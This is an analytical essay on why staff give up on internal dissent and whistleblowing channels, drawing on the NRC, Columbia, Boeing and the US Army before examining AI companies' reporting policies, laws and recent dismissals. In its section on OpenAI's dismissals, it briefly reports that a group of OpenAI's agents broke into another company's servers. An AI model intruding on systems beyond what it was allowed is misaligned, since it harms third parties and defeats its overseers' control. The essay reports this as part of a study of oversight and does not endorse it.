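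It is also slow. A DPO and an appeal together take about ten months, even when both meet their targets. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 told the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, so an engineer who disputes a technical position could still be waiting for her final answer when the agency issues a licence that relies on that position.

The best evaluation comes from inside the agency. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about DPOs and non-concurrence, a related process for objecting to drafts. Dissenters mostly doubted that the processes led to good decisions, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained about how many staff hours the processes took. Harrison called this conflict the project's biggest challenge, because the processes had to become more effective while taking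 less time.

Harrison gives the same two reasons for silence as the research on voice. Some staff don't trust the process to reach the right decision, and others expect it to hurt them. He adds that one person's bad experience can deter colleagues who hear about it. His interviews also suggest that the two beliefs are connected, since a main reason staff saw using the processes as a negative experience was that they thought them ineffective. An engineer who expects to lose may also worry more about looking foolish or disloyal, even though the decision rule treats futility and fear as separate terms.

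Harrison's interviewees broadly agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing and a response. The principle is admirable, but an engineer who believed the processes never changed a decision would have no reason to go to the trouble of using them except a sense of duty or the wish to be on record.

How often DPOs change decisions is hard to establish. Harrison found that the agency's tracking data confirmed complaints about delay but could not confirm the others. He warned that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. His project also covered NASA, the aviation regulator (the FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and none had a measure of success beyond staff surveys. The FDA had improved its survey results by making differing opinions much more visible to staff, which fits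 the idea that people learn from what happens to their colleagues.

In a 2013 survey of NRC staff, 75 percent of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after a formal objection, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Utility Dive reports that in 2016 every DPO user who responded felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. That finding comes from a study by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both dissent processes for years and who, according to Lochbaum's *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), retired in the month the agency circulated it. People with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, and some might have received poor reviews anyway. But Pedersen had no obvious reason to make her own programmes look bad.

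Fear may still not be the main reason most staff avoid DPOs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* says that 13 percent of staff in 2015 felt they could not disclose a suspected violation of law without reprisal, while only 15 percent would be willing to raise a safety concern through a DPO. These questions differ, and the organisation is a critic of the agency. Still, many of the staff who avoid DPOs may not be especially frightened, but may think a DPO is too much work or prefer to talk to their manager.

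The agency has acted on much of Harrison's advice. Its 2023 rules added an attempt to reach informal agreement within ten working days and a team of respected experts to clarify the issue early. But nearly 50 years after the agency created the procedure, people who know it well still think it needs work. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a June 2025 workshop where former commissioners, senior leaders and staff spent one of four sessions on how to improve DPOs and related processes.

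### Columbia's missing photographs

A procedure with a six-month target would have been too slow to help the crew of the space shuttle Columbia, who had 16 days. A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing during the launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers who studied the launch film wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but this never happened. On 1 February the damaged shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven people aboard.

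In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three separate requests for pictures. One came from the head of the group that reviewed launch film, another from a contractor, and the third from Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the damage. Rocha emailed his engineering manager to ask whether they could "beg" for outside help.

Managers had already begun to approach the Defense Department for the pictures when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a requirement for them. She asked within the mission's chain of command, found nobody who claimed one, and stopped the inquiry to the Defense Department. The damage team would have claimed one, but its request had gone up through the engineering department instead.

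The engineers learned that their request for pictures had been refused, but not that the reason was a missing requirement. To get the pictures, they also had to show that the damage was serious enough to need them, which they couldn't do without the pictures. The board pointed out that NASA normally made engineers prove that a flight was safe, but that these engineers had to prove it was unsafe.

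Rocha then wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told the board that he did not want to jump the chain of command and that, having raised the matter once, he would defer to management's judgement.

Neither fear nor futility fully explains why Rocha stopped asking. He had spoken up, and nobody had threatened him, but he treated a refusal as final because that was how a good engineer behaved at NASA. A promise of protection might not have changed his mind, but an explanation for the refusal might have. If Ham had told the team that she could find no requirement for pictures, Rocha could have stated one in a single email. The experiments on rejected ideas suggest that an explanation makes people more willing to contribute again, and here it would also have exposed Ham's mistake while there was still time to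 correct it.

### Boeing's Speak Up reports

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Workers had opened it at the factory and closed it again without the bolts that held it in place. Seven weeks later, an expert group that Congress had ordered submitted a review of Boeing's safety culture to the FAA. The group had begun work in early 2023 and drew on more than 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior managers and everyone else, and met employees who doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

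One of those systems is Speak Up, a confidential portal. In April 2024, Boeing announced that reports to the portal since January were up more than 500 percent compared with 2023. The company described the increase as progress toward a reporting culture free of fear. The announcement was part of Boeing's response to Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer who told a Senate subcommittee that month that his managers had ignored his concerns and threatened him.

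Trust probably didn't grow sixfold in a few months. In the simple model of how beliefs change, a newcomer who sees management act on one report raises her estimate of p only from 0.5 to 0.6. Publicity works much faster. After the accident, every Boeing employee knew what a missing bolt could do, and people who had put up with a sloppy procedure for years had a new reason to report it. Managers also halted production for a day at a time to discuss quality with factory staff. Some of the extra reports were presumably about old problems.

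Pressure from the FAA probably also contributed. The agency gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems, and executives badly needed signs of improvement. Once a company uses the number of reports as evidence of a healthy culture, managers have a reason to solicit reports whether or not they can deal with them.

Publicity can also affect trust, though. In February 2024, an employee could reasonably have thought that managers were more likely to act on a report than in December, because regulators and reporters were watching. Her higher p would be genuine, but it might fall again once the scrutiny ended.

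The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the accident in June 2025. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory staff, and found that the company's safety management system had not identified and reduced risks in advance. It also asked the FAA to convene an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The board's criticism of the system concerns the period before the accident, so it doesn't contradict Boeing's account of what came later. But the investigators evidently did not think 17 months of extra reporting had settled whether the culture was sound.

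The best test would be to check how many people who first used Speak Up in early 2024 used it again a year later, and to compare those who got an answer with those who did not. If publicity explains the rise, most will have reported once and stopped, but if Boeing has earned their trust, many will have reported new problems, including some that embarrass their own managers.

### Statements that officers must sign

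Diplomats, nuclear engineers and factory workers can give up and stay silent, but US Army officers often can't, because the Army requires them to certify that their soldiers have completed training, inspections and paperwork. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, describes how officers respond to these requirements.

A 2002 study by Wong found that US Army company commanders had about 256 days a year available for training and 297 days of mandatory training to fit into them. Even a commander who did nothing else could complete only 86 percent of it. Yet units routinely reported full compliance, so many of those reports must have been false.

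Wong and Gerras interviewed officers across the Army about how this happened. Most began by insisting on their own honesty, then described cases in which they had signed for things that nobody had done. In one case, squads had their smartest soldier take an online course nine times so that the other members would each have a certificate. Officers talked of "checking the box" or "massaging" a figure, and rarely called it lying. Many also assumed that the people who asked for the information didn't really believe it.

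The decision rule explains this well if silence isn't an option. An officer must report either that the training is complete or that it isn't. The false answer carries almost no risk for her, because everybody gives it and nobody seems to check. The honest answer starts an argument with her superiors and makes her unit look worse than others that did no better. If she also thinks that nobody will use the figure, she has no reason to accept those consequences. Fear and futility therefore both lead her to give the false answer, and the reporting rate stays at 100 percent.

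Wong and Gerras argue that the harm goes beyond inaccurate training records, because officers become ethically numb after signing many such statements. They give examples of false reporting from combat zones as well as from offices at home. Their argument is plausible but hard to establish from interviews, since an officer who lies about a course may already have been willing to lie about a patrol. They also don't estimate how many reports are false. Their clearest evidence is still the gap between 256 days and 297, because it doesn't depend on officers admitting that they lied.

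Making reports compulsory is a poor way to fix a reporting channel that staff have stopped using, because it brings the number of reports back up and so removes the one clear sign that something was wrong. A milder version of this problem occurred at the railway site where protection from discipline kept reports coming even as their quality fell.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Inquiries into disasters nearly always find someone who saw it coming. This is partly because organisations ignore good warnings, and partly because inquiries start from the disaster and work backwards.

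Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 warnings from staff over ten years. Managers at the first dismiss 100 of them, and managers at the second dismiss 900. Each company has two disasters, each after a different dismissed warning. The inquiry reports at both companies will read almost identically, with an engineer who was right and a manager who would not listen. The other 98 dismissed warnings at the first company, and 898 at the second, led to no accident and so to no inquiry. Readers of the reports therefore could not tell that the first company acted on 90 percent of its warnings and the second on 10 percent.

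Foam loss was this sort of risk. The Columbia board found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 shuttle flights with usable pictures. An engineer who had predicted disaster each time would have been wrong more than 60 times before she was right. The safe landings reassured NASA's managers, which explains how sensible people came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. They were wrong to be reassured, because a hazard that kills a crew once in 100 flights will look harmless on nearly all of them.

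Hindsight makes the managers look even worse. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told thought the ending had been more predictable than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Anyone who reads Rocha's unsent email today knows what happened ten days later, which Ham didn't know at the time.

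Inquiries are still useful. The emails and meeting notes in the Columbia report date from before the accident, so hindsight can't have changed what people wrote. They are good evidence of the route a concern took and where it stopped, but not of how often concerns stop there.

The Dissent Channel's archive could help with that, because the department kept messages whether or not events proved them right. Berndt and Holzer mention several that now seem prescient, including ones on Soviet economic reform and the end of martial law in Poland, but they don't list the ones that proved mistaken. The department has declassified many of the older messages and its replies. A researcher could draw a random sample, remove anything that reveals what happened next, and ask specialists to judge each argument on what its author could have known. Comparing those judgments with the official replies would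 show whether the department dismissed strong arguments as readily as weak ones.

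## Risk reporting inside AI companies

Outsiders can read many of the State Department's old dissents, but no AI company has opened a comparable archive. Most public information about risk reporting at these companies comes from their written policies and from staff who resigned, lost their jobs or spoke to journalists and campaigners. The policies describe the reporting channels in some detail, but it is much less clear how often staff use them.

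### OpenAI's two kinds of report

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January (OpenAI, 2026), divides reports into two kinds. Misconduct covers breaches of the law or company policy, including intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies. An "AI safety concern" is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society, such as one about a gap in a launch process. The State Department and the nuclear regulator separate wrongdoing from disagreement in much the same way.

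OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, to one of several departments, or anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and gives an update within 30 days, except in unusual circumstances. After an investigation, it tells the person who made the report as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow. If the report concerned retaliation or harassment, someone may contact that person 30 to 45 days later to check that they have not suffered for reporting.

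OpenAI handles safety concerns differently. It would rather staff discuss them in ordinary research and launch meetings, because resolving them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can take it to the Compliance team, by name or through the Integrity Line. Compliance consults people who know the subject and checks whether the right decision-makers have enough information. It may conclude that they do, or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and stresses that it is not a formal investigation. The company promises to say when the review has ended, but to communicate outcomes only "to the extent appropriate".

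If the engineer with the monitoring script reports that a colleague deliberately switched it off against company policy, she can expect an update within a month. But if she reports that the script is too weak to rely on, OpenAI could tell her six months later that the review is over and still have kept its promises. She might learn that the right people had made the decision, but not what they thought of her argument.

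The compliance check is still worth having. The Columbia engineers never got their photographs because the manager who stopped the inquiry didn't know who wanted them. Someone assigned to ask whether she had enough information might have found out who did. The check should also be quicker than one of the nuclear regulator's expert panels.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report concerns about AI companies, assessed the policy soon after its release. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates it the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. It praises the two-day and 30-day deadlines without mentioning that OpenAI sets them only for misconduct. It also notes that staff who disagree with the outcome of their report cannot appeal or go directly to the board committee.

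### Anthropic's process for reporting noncompliance

Anthropic gives its staff three main channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for concerns and suggestions, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company's published rules mostly concern the anonymous channel.

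Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can send reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. The second option matters because the officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models, and a report may challenge one of those decisions. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, its recipients must include a board member.

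In its whistleblowing policy, Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and document what it finds. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, whether or not the investigation supported them. But the policy contains no promise to tell the reporter anything. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports go through a tool from NAVEX, an outside company. Reporters can log back in to read messages there, so Anthropic could reply even to someone it cannot identify.

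Much of what worries safety staff would not violate the policy. For example, since February 2026, Anthropic has set out its safety plans in a roadmap of public goals that it says "are not hard commitments". A researcher who sees the company falling behind on one of these goals has no noncompliance to report unless the company hides the failure.

An employee with concerns may get further with the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. While preparing each one, the company asks staff to point out weak methods and missing evidence. Their feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for approval, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Critics can therefore reach the top of the company without filing a complaint, and they know that someone wants their criticism,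 although nobody has to answer it.

In July 2026, Anthropic also stopped promising the fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees will still get it, and the others will see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but the change means a smaller share of staff can check all the evidence.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

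The other three companies have published less. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked AI companies to describe their whistleblowing rules, and Google DeepMind and xAI answered. Meta has disclosed that it has a policy but not what the policy contains. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, responded to questions for Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

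| Channel | Who receives a report | What reply the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the Integrity Line | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, an update within 30 days, then the outcome where possible |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | Notice that the review has ended, with no deadline |
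| Anthropic, noncompliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | None in the scaling policy |
| Google DeepMind | The board, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | Acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and the outcome within 90 |
| xAI | Legal, HR or a manager | None |
| Meta | Not public | Not public |

Google DeepMind appears to have given the strongest answers about timing. It also said that staff can go to company leaders or regulators if it misses a deadline. But Google publishes only its general code of conduct, so outsiders can't check these answers against its policies. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, Google ranked in the bottom three when researchers evaluated the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands. This ranking doesn't prove the answers wrong, since a system may look worse from outside if its rules are private.

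xAI's answers suggest that its policy covers only breaches of the law. A researcher there who thinks a safety test is too weak would have to name a law the company had broken, or else rely on her manager. OpenAI also told the institute in 2025 that it had no specific timelines, so its deadlines for misconduct are new.

None of the five companies publishes what happened to the reports it received.

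### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to AIWI, it requires an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the reporter during an investigation, quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors, and an annual notice to staff about their rights. In its policy, OpenAI refers to the law but does not promise the monthly updates or quarterly reports, though AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may provide them anyway. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

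The monthly update is one of the few legal duties that address a company's silence after a report, rather than retaliation. A company could comply by saying only "still under investigation", which would barely increase the reporter's confidence that someone will act. But if she heard nothing for a month, she would know that the company was probably breaking the law, and she could tell the state's attorney general.

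SB 53 protects only "covered employees", who work on critical safety risks, although AIWI notes that OpenAI seems to open its anonymous reporting line to everyone. According to the Future of Life Institute, the law protects reports of violations of its own requirements and of specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety. An employee who thinks her colleagues have interpreted a test result too generously may not know whether the law protects her if she reports it.

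The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 gives an employer seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months after that to give feedback. The directive defines feedback as telling the reporter what the employer has done or plans to do and why, so the reporter has a right to reasons, which OpenAI's policy for safety concerns does not provide. The directive covers breaches of EU law, including, as AIWI notes, breaches of the AI Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must generally set up an internal reporting channel.

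The directive also makes it risky for an employer to ignore a report. According to OpenAI's appendix for its EU staff, the law may protect someone who goes to the press after reporting internally if the company didn't take appropriate action in time. Like SB 53, however, the directive does little for staff who simply think management has made a bad decision.

No US federal law specifically protects AI staff who report risks. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill had some support from both parties but had not passed by January 2026. Its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A policy analyst told Transformer that the definition of risk in such a law would matter a lot, because protection tied to existing laws or to public health might not cover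 unfamiliar dangers from AI.

Without such a law, staff depend heavily on company promises, which a court may not enforce. AIWI therefore advises them to consult a lawyer before raising a serious concern, even internally. It also cites the National Whistleblower Center, which tells insiders generally to avoid internal channels. This may be good advice for the person who takes it, but seeing a lawyer makes reporting harder, and a company whose staff all avoided internal channels would receive few reports, however well it responded to them.

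### Staff who doubt that reporting is worthwhile

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. It also says that AI staff suspect reporting is futile and fear it may even be "a trap" that causes them trouble at work, but it gives no figures for either concern.

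These findings probably overstate how much AI staff in general distrust their companies. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are likely to have more doubts than their colleagues, and AIWI uses the findings to argue for a campaign it runs. The findings about what staff don't know are more convincing, since people have little reason to pretend they don't know about a hotline.

Fear can also keep staff from learning how to report risks. One person told AIWI that asking about the company's procedures felt uncomfortable. A former insider said that managers were automatically told who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. If so, anyone who took the training because they were considering a report would have alerted their managers.

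AIWI has also designed a survey for staff at Microsoft and the five companies above, and plans to publish a report on it. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, so the answers could help show whether staff stay silent because they are afraid or because they think reporting is futile. But respondents don't have to name their employer, and a single survey can't show whether trust is falling. In the invitation, AIWI promises to collect no metadata, then says that, to detect impostors, it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Technically literate staff may notice the contradiction and decline to take part.

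People who reported something and saw no result would provide better evidence that reporting is futile. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects 22 cases, 16 of them from insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. In one case, xAI's safety team had raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and nobody acted on them. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. If the account is accurate, it is a clear example of a report failing because the recipient did nothing.

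The other six cases involve named people from Facebook, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tesla, all of whom tried internal channels before going outside the company. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google to explain a secret project to build a censored search engine for China, and then resigned. His case fits futility best, because he asked a question and did not get an adequate answer.

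AIWI found that some change at the company followed every named case, but it chose the 22 cases from more than 70, and those would not have included people who gave up quietly. Some of the changes were modest. Microsoft, for example, updated some safety features of the image generator that its employee Shane Jones had criticised, but kept it on the market.

This review can't show that going public works and internal reporting fails, though staff who read it may draw that conclusion. A concern that a company resolved internally would seldom become a public case. The same bias affects James Ball's observation in Transformer that almost all of the whistleblowers he has worked with as a journalist had first tried an official channel and failed, since people whose channels worked had no need to call him.

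### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said its investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust, said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

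Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, while it investigated how a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The three say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

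Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI's policy protects anyone who raises a safety concern in good faith, but it also lists mishandling restricted data and unauthorised disclosure as misconduct. A researcher who sends an outside evaluator too much detail could be raising a concern in good faith and still be committing misconduct. The policy protects reports to outside authorities, but it defines these as government bodies, and METR isn't one. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it was trying to protect.

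The effect on colleagues depends on what they believe about the dismissals. Suppose one colleague values her job at 2,000 hours of her time and thinks she has a one in 1,000 chance of losing it if she reports a problem. Her f is then 2. If the dismissals raise her estimate to one in 100, her f rises to 20. With c = 1, she will no longer report a problem with V = 10, even if she is certain that someone will act. She will report a problem with V = 30 only if p is at least 0.7, compared with 0.1 before.

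Even if OpenAI was right to fire Korbak, Wang and Balesni, colleagues who don't know which rule they broke can't be sure of following it. The three make this argument in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that former colleagues are now afraid to work in ways that were normal until the dismissals, and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they also write that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly before the dismissals, which is more favourable to OpenAI than one might expect from people it had just fired.

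If they are right, fear at OpenAI rose suddenly in October rather than resulting from years of ignored reports, and faster replies would do little to reduce it. But AIWI's anonymous cases suggest that some fear existed earlier. In February 2026, insiders told journalists that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT to help identify who had access to leaked information. That concerned leaks to the press, but an employee who wants to report something anonymously may still wonder what else such a tool could find. OpenAI says it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter.

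The letter is addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Compliance can escalate a safety concern to the first two. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

### Disagreement that management has heard

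Not everyone who leaves an AI company over safety was afraid or ignored. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the AI companies of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In CNN's report, republished by KSL as *'Gambling with our lives'*, he objects to what Anthropic was doing and does not complain that it ignored a report or threatened him.

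Coxon also told Anthropic's leaders nothing new. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that something would probably go wrong with some company's AI system. Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and added that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Anthropic answered that it had always been open about the risks and had built some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. A better hotline would not have changed Coxon's case, because both sides already knew the facts and disagreed about what to do.

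Many others have disagreed in public without leaving. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to regulate AI and slow its development. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI. Like the diplomats who signed the travel ban dissent, they may have felt safer in a large group.

The letter is weak evidence that its signers thought it was futile to try to persuade their own managers. They may have appealed to the government because they didn't think one company could solve the problem by slowing down alone. Anthropic gives the same reason in its scaling policy for not promising to meet its strictest safety recommendations unless others do too.

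Employees' views were more mixed in late November. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful models, and some thought they should stop training new ones. Several employees of leading AI companies felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that they would choose profits over safety.

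This was mostly disagreement. The employees were still arguing inside their companies, although they may have gone to a reporter because their arguments were having no effect. "Out of touch" could mean executives had not heard the warnings, or had heard them and weighed them differently. The second seems more likely at OpenAI, where the chief scientist had publicly warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it. Still, an employee who believes the company will decide based on profit has a low p, and could eventually stop arguing.

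### Whether internal warnings have changed plans

Nearly all public examples of warnings that changed an AI company's plans involve publicity. According to AIWI, Google ended its censored search engine partly because Poulson campaigned against it after resigning. Google also forced out Timnit Gebru, whose managers had approved a research paper that executives then blocked. Her internal objections achieved much less than the public response to her removal. More than 7,000 people signed an open letter in protest, members of Congress made inquiries, and Google set up a responsible AI unit.

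When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, risking about $2 million in shares. His refusal helped to expose how OpenAI used such agreements. The company published its first whistleblowing policy a few months after the dispute became public in 2024. Speaking up probably improved a reporting channel in this case, but the pressure on OpenAI came from outside the company.

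Two possible examples from 2026 are less clear. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work, but did not say whether staff had asked for this. Company leaders also seem to have adopted the language of *Pacing the Frontier*. Wang says she coined the term "pacing", Amodei published an essay about pacing the frontier, and Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry. But Amodei had been warning about the race for months before the letter, so he may already have agreed with it.

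AIWI had a similar problem when it sent OpenAI its criticisms of the company's first policy. AIWI judges that the revised policy wholly or partly addresses eight of its 13 recommendations. But OpenAI said it had already been working on the revision, so AIWI can't tell how much its advice influenced the changes. Staff who send criticism to their own management must often be just as unsure how much it mattered.

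Many internal warnings may have succeeded without anyone outside the company hearing about them. A researcher who persuades her team to postpone a launch has no reason to call a journalist, and the company may not want to publicize that its first plan was unsafe. The lack of public examples therefore doesn't show that internal warnings fail, but it leaves a new employee with little evidence that they work unless her colleagues tell her about past successes.

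### Embedded evaluators as recipients

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies, and staff might find it natural to tell them about risks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff have access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI may remove confidential information or ask for a delay.

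These evaluators would have some of the advantages NASA has when it receives aviation reports. They don't decide anyone's pay or promotion, and they know enough to judge a technical argument. Someone who talks to them also has evidence that a competent person has listened, even if management then does nothing. But like NASA, they can't fix a problem themselves, and their public reports may not mention a particular employee's concern.

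Private evaluators such as METR mainly assess the companies' models and safeguards, and staff may not know what they are allowed to tell them. The list of outside authorities in OpenAI's January policy doesn't include private evaluators. Korbak's account of his dismissal, whether or not it is complete, will make some colleagues cautious about informal conversations with METR. The dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party monitors in. The November agreements do that, but employees can't tell from the agreements alone which conversations are safe.

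### No public data on decay

No leading AI company publishes data that would show whether its staff are giving up on its reporting channels. AIWI rated six companies and found that none had released figures on how many reports it received, how it resolved them or whether the people who made them were satisfied. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it once informally shared some information about how its system was used during a review with METR. Such figures are common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

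Some of the data probably exists. Anthropic's board should have quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, and SB 53 requires large developers to give their officers and directors similar information. But the records will cover only a short period. OpenAI's Integrity Line is less than three years old, and the separate process for AI safety concerns dates from January 2026. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic published a partial one the following month.

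Even complete figures for 2026 would be hard to interpret. The break-in at Hugging Face in July gave OpenAI's staff new things to report, much as the loose door panel did at Boeing, but the dismissals in October gave them a reason to keep quiet. From November they may also have started telling embedded evaluators about problems they would once have reported to Compliance.

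## How an AI company could design a channel that staff keep using

Some definitions of a healthy reporting culture mention fear but not futility. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), for example, uses a definition in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns "without fear of negative consequences". The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, also says staff should feel certain that a concern will lead to appropriate corrective action. An AI company can't honestly promise that, because many concerns will be mistaken. It can promise that someone with the power to act will consider each concern by a known date and explain the decision.

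### A deadline and a named owner

An acknowledgement is more useful if it gives the date by which the reporter will hear the decision. Without a date, a reporter who hears nothing has to guess whether the recipient is slow or has ignored her.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, want deadlines for the authorities that receive reports from AI staff, because without them potential whistleblowers tend to believe that nobody will act. They call this belief the primary deterrent to whistleblowing, a stronger claim than the survey evidence supports. A deadline is easy to set, but missing one probably does more damage than not setting one. The evidence for deadlines is weak, since nobody seems to have tested one by itself.

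Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each company make a senior employee formally accountable for its response to outside evaluators. The same person could be accountable for its response to staff concerns. The railway site supports this, since senior managers there didn't approve fixes in time and staff became less willing to report, but it is only one site.

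Charnock and colleagues warn that such an employee may have reasons to play down awkward findings, or may lack the standing to impose expensive changes. A power to delay a training run or release would help with the lack of standing, though this is an inference and not part of their proposal. Each delay could last five working days, after which the chief executive would have to extend or end it in writing. Some delays would be for mistaken concerns, and staff who dislike a launch for other reasons might learn to stall it with a report. The five-day limit reduces the time lost in both cases.

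### Replies that give reasons

The reporter's p is how often she thinks someone capable considers a report, multiplied by how often she thinks that person then acts on it. Suppose she thinks someone capable considers half of all reports and acts on 60 percent of those. Her p is then 0.3, so at V = 10 and c + f = 3 her next report is only just worth making.

Now suppose she knows that everyone whose report is considered gets a reply. (Her starting beliefs here are Beta(2,2) for consideration and Beta(6,4) for action.) If she hears nothing, she concludes that consideration is rarer than she thought, her p falls to 0.24, and she stops. If she gets a reasoned refusal, her p rises to 0.33 because she has learned that somebody considered her argument, even though the refusal also makes her more pessimistic about how often reports succeed. But she stops after the seventh refusal in a row, so explanations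 can't keep staff using a channel that never changes anything.

There is better evidence for explaining refusals than for most of these features, though it comes from outsiders who submitted ideas online and had little at stake. Charnock and colleagues want companies to publish their reasons for declining an evaluator's recommendations, and explaining refusals to staff is a small extension of that idea. The main drawback is the expert time required. If a careful reply takes a senior researcher three hours, answering 200 concerns a year would take 15 working weeks.

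### A digest for all staff

A regular digest of concerns and outcomes would let staff learn from reports they didn't make. The NRC similarly lists the subject of each accepted differing professional opinion on an internal website while the case is pending, and a weekly report summarises the cases the agency makes public.

The evidence that publicity helps is mixed. Reporting rose in Kampala when whole neighbourhoods heard that the city was using their reports, but trust also rose at two railway sites that publicised their fixes poorly.

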